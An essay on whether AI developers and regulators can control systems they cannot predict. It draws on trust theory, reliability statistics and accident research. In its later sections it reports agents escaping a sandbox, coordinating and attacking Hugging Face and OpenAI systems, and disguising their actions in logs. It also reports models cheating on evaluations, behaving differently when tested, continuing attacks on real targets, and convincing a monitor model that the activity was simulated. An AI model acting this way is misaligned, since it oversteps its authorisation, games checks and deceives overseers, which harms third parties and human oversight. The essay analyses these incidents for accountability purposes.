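# Can AI developers or regulators be trusted to control systems they cannot predict?

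## What does it mean to trust an institution with a system it cannot predict?

Frontier developers are the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) names four top American laboratories: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google (whose AI arm is Google DeepMind) and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Meta and Microsoft also build large models, and Chinese startups make most of the best "open" models, which anybody can download and modify. These companies do most of the work of controlling their own models, and governments depend heavily on what the companies tell them.

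The difficulty begins with how AI models are made. Conventional software does what its programmers wrote. If a bank's program charges the wrong fee, an engineer can find the line that sets the fee and change it. A large AI model has no such line because it is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. Training software then gives the network a stretch of text, has it assign a probability to every possible next word fragment, and adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. The developer then trains the network further on conversations and tasks, scoring each attempt and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common.

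Engineers choose the text, the scoring and the method of adjustment, but not what each weight does, which they mostly don't know. They can print out every weight, and researchers have linked some patterns inside networks to recognisable concepts, but nobody can yet read the weights like a program and predict how the model will respond to a new kind of request. Scores don't reveal what a model has learned either. A model that scores highly for code that passes a test may have learned to write good code or to fool the test, and its score would be the same in both cases.

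Developers therefore learn what a model does largely by trying it, which covers only a sample of the situations it will encounter. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares this with the older problem of COMPAS, a program American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if a court forced disclosure. Recent frontier models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that full access to the weights and training logs does not solve this problem. He says all oversight presupposes an overseer who can evaluate the thing overseen. His comparison covers six cases, which he rated alone, and he offers its patterns as hypotheses, but it is hard to dispute that oversight requires such an overseer.

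### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, objects to the common wish for more trust. Bernie Madoff's clients trusted the financier a great deal, and he stole their savings. O'Neill wants more trust in the trustworthy and less in everybody else. Trust is a response to another party, and we should judge whether that party is trustworthy. The answer depends on the task. One might trust a schoolteacher to teach small children to read but not to drive the school minibus. O'Neill's question, "To do what?", therefore applies to AI companies too. Here the task is keeping a very capable system under control, and a good record with customers' credit cards is not much evidence that a company can do that.

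O'Neill judges trustworthiness by competence, honesty and reliability. In a British Academy briefing, O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, carry the same standards over to corporations, and reliability there means reliability in being honest and competent. For a frontier developer, the most worrying test of reliability comes when the safe course would cost it money or its place in the race. The three points to ask about any institution in charge of such a system are then these:

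- Competence: can it control the system?
- Honesty: does it report what it knows, including how much it doesn't know?
- Commitment: will it act when acting is costly?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes Katherine Hawley's view that people are trustworthy in some respect if they act in accordance with their commitments, whatever their motives. This view is useful for judging companies, because outsiders have little way of checking whether a chief executive is sincere. One criticism is that commitments may be implicit or unwelcome, so an onlooker can't infer much from them about what a person will do, but this matters less where a company has published its promises. Andrew Kirton's objection is harder to set aside. He describes an enlisted sailor, struggling in the water after a shipwreck, who trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to pick up the officers first,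 because the officers were relatively safe on lifeboats. The rescuers did their duty, and he felt betrayed. Similarly, a developer could follow its published policy exactly and still fail to address a danger that the policy doesn't cover.

Competence, honesty and commitment can fail separately. Suppose that a car's brakes have worn thin. A conscientious mechanic with a faulty gauge measures them, finds nothing wrong and says so. He is honest and would have held the car back had he known, so only his competence has failed, and a good gauge would help. With a good gauge, he might find the wear but still tell the owner that the brakes are fine, because he wants to hide that he botched the job last year. That is a failure of honesty. Or he might find the wear and tell her the truth, but hand over the keys despite his promise never to release an unsafe car, because she is a valuable customer and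 is threatening to go elsewhere. In that case his commitment has failed, and a better gauge would no more prevent this than it would prevent the lie.

The faulty gauge deserves the most thought in the case of AI, because the mechanic doesn't know the gauge is faulty. O'Neill mentions friends who overestimate their own competence. A developer that does the same can sincerely give a false assurance. It can also sincerely promise to stop if a model becomes dangerous, then fail to notice when that happens. An honest developer that cannot predict its model can report what it tested, what happened, and the limits of what it knows, but it cannot vouch for how the model will behave in general.

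The political scientist Russell Hardin's idea of encapsulated interest is one explanation of why a mechanic or a company would meet these standards. In a passage from his 2002 book, reproduced by InterPARES Trust, he writes that I trust you because "you value the continuation of our relationship" and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account. This fits a garage that depends on returning customers well. It also explains how strangers with no affection for each other manage to do business.

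But the account has a gap that matters for AI companies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He looks after the interests that keep them in their jobs and disregards one that they don't know is at stake. A developer that wants to keep its customers likewise has good reason to prevent the failures they notice. The customer relationship gives it weaker reason to spend money on preventing hidden dangers, or dangers to people who never bought anything from it. A large enough disaster would hurt the company too, but it may still take a risk if most of the harm would fall on others.

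Hardin's theory is that trusting someone means having a belief about what is in their interest. *Finding Trust in Government* quotes his conclusion that most people in a large modern society would therefore find it "conceptually and epistemologically impossible" to trust their government. If he is right, the same seems to apply equally to a company with hundreds of millions of users. Möllering (2013), in *Comment on Hardin, ‘Government without trust’*, thinks that "impossible" is too strong and that people may trust a system as a whole. Either way, most citizens will never know an AI company well enough to judge it as they judge their mechanic, so they need some other kind of evidence.

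O'Neill suggests checking whether an institution has made itself vulnerable to the people it wants to trust it. The shop where she buys her socks does this by taking them back without asking questions, and a shop that sold bad socks would soon lose money on that offer. Similarly, others can rely on a credible commitment because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. Publishing documents achieves less. O'Neill and Bardrick note that transparency only puts content in the public domain, where people with less time or knowledge often cannot assess it. Formal checks can also backfire. For example, a midwife told O'Neill that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby.

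### Who writes the rules and who checks them

Under self-regulation, an industry or company writes, applies and checks its own safety rules. Frontier developers do this through safety frameworks and voluntary commitments. Safety frameworks are published policies on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Voluntary commitments are public promises that the law does not require and that set no penalty for breaking them. Rost describes such commitments as the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable existing systems.

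Under delegated certification, a regulator sets an official safety check and lets the company's own staff or models carry out part of it. For example, the state might require a brake certificate and allow the garage's mechanic to sign it. Under full government regulation, a public authority writes binding rules, checks compliance and can punish a breach. Mixed forms include self-regulatory organisations, which are industry bodies that write and enforce binding rules for their members under government supervision, and outside evaluators, which are separate from the developer and test its models or review its safety practices.

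Khan points out in *Slippery slop* that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies, and both the European Union and California have AI laws. The current dispute is about binding safety rules made for frontier models, and who should write and check them.

There is a serious argument for leaving much of that to the companies, which know their systems best. In *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a member of the advisory board of the American nuclear industry's peer-review institute credits the institute's success to the experts the industry supplied, and warns that review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than nothing. He has a stake in the example, but his point about expertise holds without it. If even the people who trained a model struggle to say what it will do, an inspector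 who has never trained one is at a greater disadvantage. He also separates learning about new risks and spreading the lessons, which peers do well, from imposing rules and penalties. People tend to lump the two jobs together as regulation.

Companies can also rewrite a testing policy within weeks of discovering a new behaviour, whereas a statute that names particular tests may be out of date when it takes effect. Regulation is also slow to begin. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission followed in 1934, five years after the stock market crashed, and that federal oversight of coal dust began in 1969, although black lung was a known disease of coal miners in the mid-nineteenth century. But this record also counts against self-regulation, because the mines had no federal rule on dust for about a century and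 the industry's own practice didn't make up for its absence.

City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* goes further, arguing that nobody in government can or should try to work out the rules, and that the firms causing the disruption must frame them. It draws on the law professor Aram Gavoor, who observes that companies govern themselves partly to avoid state intervention. This motive doesn't depend on anyone's virtue, but it works only if the threat of intervention is credible. The nuclear adviser thinks the American government may have lost the ability to intervene credibly, whoever is president.

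Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, objects that companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones to assess its risks and decide how much risk society accepts. Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, cites Meta as a precedent. Its self-governance from around 2018 seemed to her meant to head off scrutiny, and she adds that jury trials later revealed the company was concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

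### The position in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 leading developers were asking for more than self-regulation. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI made this request in September, after its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The requests were not entirely consistent, since the Los Angeles Times quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in October in favour of a "lighter touch regulatory stance". The accord that the companies signed at the White House on 29 September was voluntary, and *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) explains that it leaves them free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

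The requests grew stronger on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the US government to have the power to temporarily halt development of dangerous models, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Hours later Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, because even with a perfectly aligned system "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a milder request, endorsing a call for a global pact to keep humans in control. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, took these statements to mean that the builders "don't trust themselves". That is their interpretation, but Altman and Brockman did at least openly express doubt about competence, despite having strong commercial reasons to sound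 competent.

Olson reported in September that few people really trust the industry, or the safety advocates who come from inside it. He relied on critics' statements rather than a survey, and their complaints were mostly about conflicts of interest. Anthropic was warning of catastrophe while preparing an enormous sale of shares. Sceptics said that METR, which Anthropic had suggested as an outside evaluator, has financial and personal ties to the company. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere, but noted that his proposals would also be good for his business. The White House adviser David Sacks called the proposals "regulatory capture", which means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. He was particularly worried about rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups can't.

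Campaign groups drew the opposite conclusion from a similar distrust. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its co-signatories complained that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. They concluded that government, not the companies, must set binding standards.

A request for a law is weak evidence by O'Neill's test of vulnerability, because the developer making it gives up little until the law passes. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks is somewhat better evidence, since Amodei could fairly call that "very substantial" when rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. But the company chose the delay and can end it. Amodei had also called for oversight in an essay of 12 September, but when VandeHei and Allen looked back in early December, they found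 no new laws and no real enforcement.

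## Can anyone control what they cannot predict?

Altman and Brockman said that something vastly beyond our understanding "may" also be beyond our control. They were right to hedge, because people control many things they can't predict in detail. A bridge designer doesn't know which lorries will be on the bridge at any given moment, but can work out the heaviest load that traffic could plausibly put on it and design it to hold more than that.

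A safety margin like this depends on a known range of behaviour. The designer only needs to know how large the load could get, and she can count on steel that holds forty tonnes to hold thirty. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that software lacks this continuity. It fails on "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" rather than under too much of some measurable stress. A program can handle a hard input and then fail on one that looks easier, so it is unclear what quantity an engineer would add a margin to.

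Containment, such as a blast wall around a chemical reactor, lets a plant survive a reaction that nobody foresaw. It works if failures stay small enough for the wall to withstand. Staged trials also need failures to be small. A drug company gives a new drug to a few dozen volunteers before it gives it to thousands, which makes sense only if an early failure is tolerable and the volunteers resemble later patients. Shutdown works only if somebody has time to notice the fault, decide that it is serious and press the button before the damage is done.

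A chatbot that suggests bad recipes meets these conditions fairly well, since the harm is small and the cook soon notices it. Agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, meet them less well. An agent that can write and run code may damage other people's computers before anyone reads its logs. Agents are also harder to contain. Engineers can calculate the steam pressure in a boiler, but a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) may have to hold a program that can look for holes in it, and OpenAI's agents got out of one in July 2026. Control without prediction is therefore possible in principle, but a developer has to show that the conditions for it hold, usually by running tests.

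### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of its uses, and a developer runs n independent trials. Each trial goes well with probability 1 − p, so all of them go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If all of them do go well, the developer can set an upper limit on p by ruling out, by convention, any value that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest value not ruled out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3, and the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n.

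After 3,000 test runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If a million people then use the model once each, the developer's evidence is compatible with about 1,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests don't establish that.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
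| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

This rule is useful when a company announces a perfect score. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. That is a big improvement on this test, however many runs there were. But if there were 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and with 1,000 runs it could be as high as about 0.3%.

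Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI, when computers began to fly aircraft. A critical aircraft system is usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to check a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy of the system, they would expect to wait over a million years for a single failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate well.

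Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion with a different argument. They considered an observer who has watched a program run without failure for some time t₀ and has no other information about it. For this observer, the probability that the program will run without failure for a further time t is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A thousand hours without failure therefore give only an even chance of another thousand. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must first watch a billion of them, or else start with a strong belief in the program for some other reason.

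Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem. Developers find the faults that show up most often first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault. This seems a particular worry with AI models, because training away one bad behaviour changes weights that affect many others, and any earlier runs without failures were then runs of a slightly different system.

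A company's past success is another possible reason for confidence, but a weak one. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we know nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer whose ten models have all been safe, that is 11/12, and a one in twelve chance of failure is high if the failure is a catastrophe. This estimate also depends on the generous assumption that the eleventh model is the same sort of thing as the first ten. Combining a good record with clean tests helps, but not dramatically. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can organize such evidence but can't make up for a shortage of it.

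None of this rules out very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention the American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But they claim we wouldn't know we had such software until it had been in use for a very long time. New frontier models replace old ones sooner than that.

AI developers could reply that they can run thousands of copies of a model at once, whereas a flight computer has to run in real time on expensive hardware. Butler and Finelli concede that very high reliability can be measurable if a system rarely receives inputs and testers can run it quickly. I think the reply succeeds for short tasks, where three million runs may be affordable. It works less well for tasks that last for days, and someone or something must still judge whether each run went well. The larger problem lies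 in the formula's assumptions, and more runs will not fix it.

### Why AI strains the assumptions

The 3/n bound applies to uses that resemble the tests. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that nobody knew how to calculate a program's reliability in one setting from its reliability in another. Testers can choose representative cases for a flight computer, whose inputs are things like airspeed and altitude. It is hard to imagine a representative sample of what hundreds of millions of people will ask of a general-purpose model, especially when some are trying to make it misbehave.

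The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a developer's 3,000 runs are 100 attempts at each of 30 scenarios, and the scenario largely determines whether the model misbehaves. Then the developer has closer to 30 trials, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

A similar problem affects safeguards in which several systems check each other. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote on each action and that each err once in a million executions. If their errors are independent, two will err together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, the system fails about once in a hundred million hours. If the errors are not independent, the chance of failure in any hour could be as high as about 1%.

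Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later experiments by others confirmed this. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

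Copies of an AI model are much more likely to fail together than those 27 versions, because they share every weight. A request that makes one copy fail is likely to make the others fail too. If a bank replaced 10,000 human clerks, who make different mistakes, with 10,000 copies of one model, all the copies might make the same mistake at once. Using one model to monitor another has the same weakness if the two have similar training, although a monitor that fails on different requests would still be worth having.

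Finally, the system must not detect that it is being tested, or at least must not behave differently if it does. A bridge carries a test lorry as it carries any other. But if a model can detect evaluations, as Rost describes, it could produce a clean run whenever a tester is watching, and even ten million clean runs might not tell us much. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports an experiment in which the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI laboratory, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, says this is no longer visible in newer models.

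### What current evaluations can measure

The difficulties so far concern how often a model does something bad. It might seem easier to measure what a model is able to do, which matters because safety frameworks tie safeguards to capabilities. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR uses a "time horizon", the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. It got three answers:

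| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Excluding the cheating left it with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

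METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement may well be sound, but it is an expert's estimate based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, supplied.

METR also found the cheating fairly reassuring. The misbehaviour was overt, and OpenAI had caught and reported incidents of its own, so METR thought worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because they might have learned to evade detection. This makes Astra's 0% harder to interpret, since the model could be well behaved or could have learned when to behave. METR says the usual testing before release can't show which is the case, and that finding out would take deep access to a developer's internal systems.

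The other recent surprise came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each completed level is the number of actions a good human player needed divided by the number the model needed, squared. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that passes the game to the model and stores its notes) and 99.9% with another.

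Some of this jump is due to how the models were tested. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports what its staff found when they examined GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to the model. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize has since also found a large gap between harnesses and now publishes both results. In a more extreme case from *ARC-AGI-3*, a handcrafted harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another.

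This sort of error is dangerous because it makes a model seem less capable than it is. A developer might test a model with a poor harness, conclude that it can't do something, and choose safeguards for its release on that basis. A customer could then get the model to do that very thing by changing two settings.

Still, much of the rise seems to be real. With the plainer harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies on equal terms, the best score rose from under 1% to 62.7% in six months. With the more generous harness, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI. It also warns that these are closed games with fixed rules, unlike the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. I wouldn't infer much about danger from a puzzle score.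 But the test's designers misjudged what it would show within months, which is discouraging for anyone who has to set a safety margin for next year's models.

### Are accidents normal?

A well-run organisation might still keep a hazardous system safe even if testing can't settle the matter, but sociologists have argued about this for decades. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* is the classic statement of the pessimistic view. Perrow thought we should expect a serious accident sooner or later, however careful the staff are, in systems whose parts interact in ways that operators can't follow and which are "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next with little slack in between. He wrote of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in the blog post *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

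High-reliability theorists looked instead at organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers. They think a good organisation can compensate for human weakness, and they don't assume that its people are unusually rational. Its leaders put safety first, it has backups for people and equipment, the staff closest to a problem have authority to act, and everyone trains constantly and studies near misses. The two camps are closer than this may suggest. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1998), which belongs to the optimistic camp, grants that the idea of normal accidents appears well grounded in both experience and theory.

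In *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theories against each other on American nuclear weapons, a case that looks favourable to the optimists because there has never been an accidental nuclear war. Working in formerly classified archives, he examined episodes including the Cuban missile crisis and the 1968 bomber accident at Thule in Greenland, and found close calls that outsiders had not known about.

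His own summary, *Limits of safety* (1995), gives three reasons why the organisations were less safe than they looked. Extra safety devices often created hidden ways for several things to fail at once, as when two alarms share a fuse. Tight coupling spread failures quickly. And people inside the organisations had their own interests, which limited how much anyone learned from accidents and near-accidents.

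The absence of an accidental nuclear war doesn't by itself show that safeguards prevented one. Optimists can argue that the safeguards worked in each close call, and this is hard to refute from the archives because no war followed, but they need evidence of why none did. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knew only that fifty years had passed without an accidental nuclear war should put the chance of another fifty without one at only 50%.

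If Perrow is right about AI, adding more monitors to a fast and poorly understood system will help less than developers hope, and may hide new faults. The better remedy would be to loosen the coupling by making agents wait for approval before irreversible actions, keeping them off networks they don't need, and giving up some uses altogether. This costs money, because speed and independence are much of what customers pay for. British nuclear guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini offer a precedent. They told designers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 representative trials without a failure could support a claim at that limit. The designers then had to get the rest of their safety from separate equipment.

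High-reliability theory focuses on how a company runs. *High reliability organizations* suggests looking for things like a safety executive with real power outside the production side of the business, and middle managers who feel able to pass on bad news. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR praised, is the kind of habit these theorists recommend. But aircraft carriers launch familiar aircraft over and over, while a frontier developer's staff may have only months to get to know a model before the next one arrives. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also argue that the theory's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

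I think Sagan's point about learning is the most awkward one for AI companies. An organisation can't become reliable by studying its near misses if its members have reasons to play them down, and outsiders who never hear of the near misses can't judge whether it is learning. Historians had to wait for the archives to open. An AI company's equivalent records are in its own logs, and the company mostly decides who can read them.

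## What did the 2026 incidents show about developers' control?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published parts of their logs because their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies had been running cybersecurity evaluations, which measure a model's hacking ability by having it try to break into a practice target. Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests because they learn little about a model's skill if it refuses to hack. The missing safeguards make the tests unusually dangerous, and the tests often take place before release, when few people outside the company have used the model.

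### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never planned to release. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

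Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also attacked OpenAI, and by 19 July they had administrator control of one of its research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could also read 956 stored secrets.

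Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scoring software to check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

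Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few withdrew, but others carried on, in one case because another agent had posted "GO". OpenAI's training may have encouraged this behaviour. In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment. Some earned high rewards that way, so OpenAI was teaching the model to get round its tests, which it realised only afterwards.

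OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal software service. Staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the service. They repaired it and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood that the message board existed or why it mattered.

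OpenAI did badly on competence, only partly because its models were hard to predict. People at the company had seen agents get out, but the news didn't reach those who could have acted on it. OpenAI also had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight during the investigation. Still, these are ordinary failures of the kind that high-reliability theorists study, and they have ordinary remedies. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

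OpenAI's record on honesty is better but mixed. On 20 July it connected itself to the break-in at Hugging Face, partly by chance, after asking Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learning that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the next. But staying silent would have been risky by then, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

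The first public account was also more favorable to OpenAI than the later one. In July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, and it mentioned no earlier warnings. The alarm that led to this discovery concerned OpenAI's own systems and went off six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. On 26 August OpenAI conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". By then, Axios reports, Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena and other states had asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI took longer to disclose that its staff had missed early signals than to disclose what its agents had done, though this does not show that it lied in July, when it called its findings preliminary.

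Outside reviewers checked only part of OpenAI's account. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, though the reviewers say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports. They did not examine the incidents in May or OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI. That account is easier to believe because it embarrasses the company, but it may be incomplete.

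The logs were not entirely reliable either, because agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues assessed. The disguises were small and the reviewers caught them, but investigators of a future incident may have to start from records that the agents have altered.

### Anthropic's four breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three break-ins at three organisations. In each case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the internet accessible.

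Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It did this in four runs, and each time it recognised that the system was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and then used that company's credentials to get further in. The third model, built for internal research, broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

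The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Neither Anthropic nor the two victims it managed to reach had noticed any of them. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the correct configuration of the test environment. For most evaluations, it had also reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the event.

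Anthropic's first search missed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. Ynet's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident* reports that the break-in went undetected until August. Anthropic found it while collecting transcripts for METR, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This search was far better than the first, but it came about because outsiders had asked for records.

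Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July it considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It thought the models had behaved much as anyone might who believed the targets were fake, and it was cautiously optimistic because the newest model had stopped by itself. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, which had relied on the models' own accounts of what they believed. Further experiments had given more worrying results.

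The experimenters restarted the models partway through the incidents, sometimes after editing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the experimenters made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had drawn some comfort from a single case of restraint by the newest model, but that may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. In a simulated version of a faulty test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside a simulation.

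One of its new monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 case. The monitor is itself a model, and it accepted Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated. Other safeguards would have caught the attack, but the case shows that a monitor can fail for the same reason as the model it watches.

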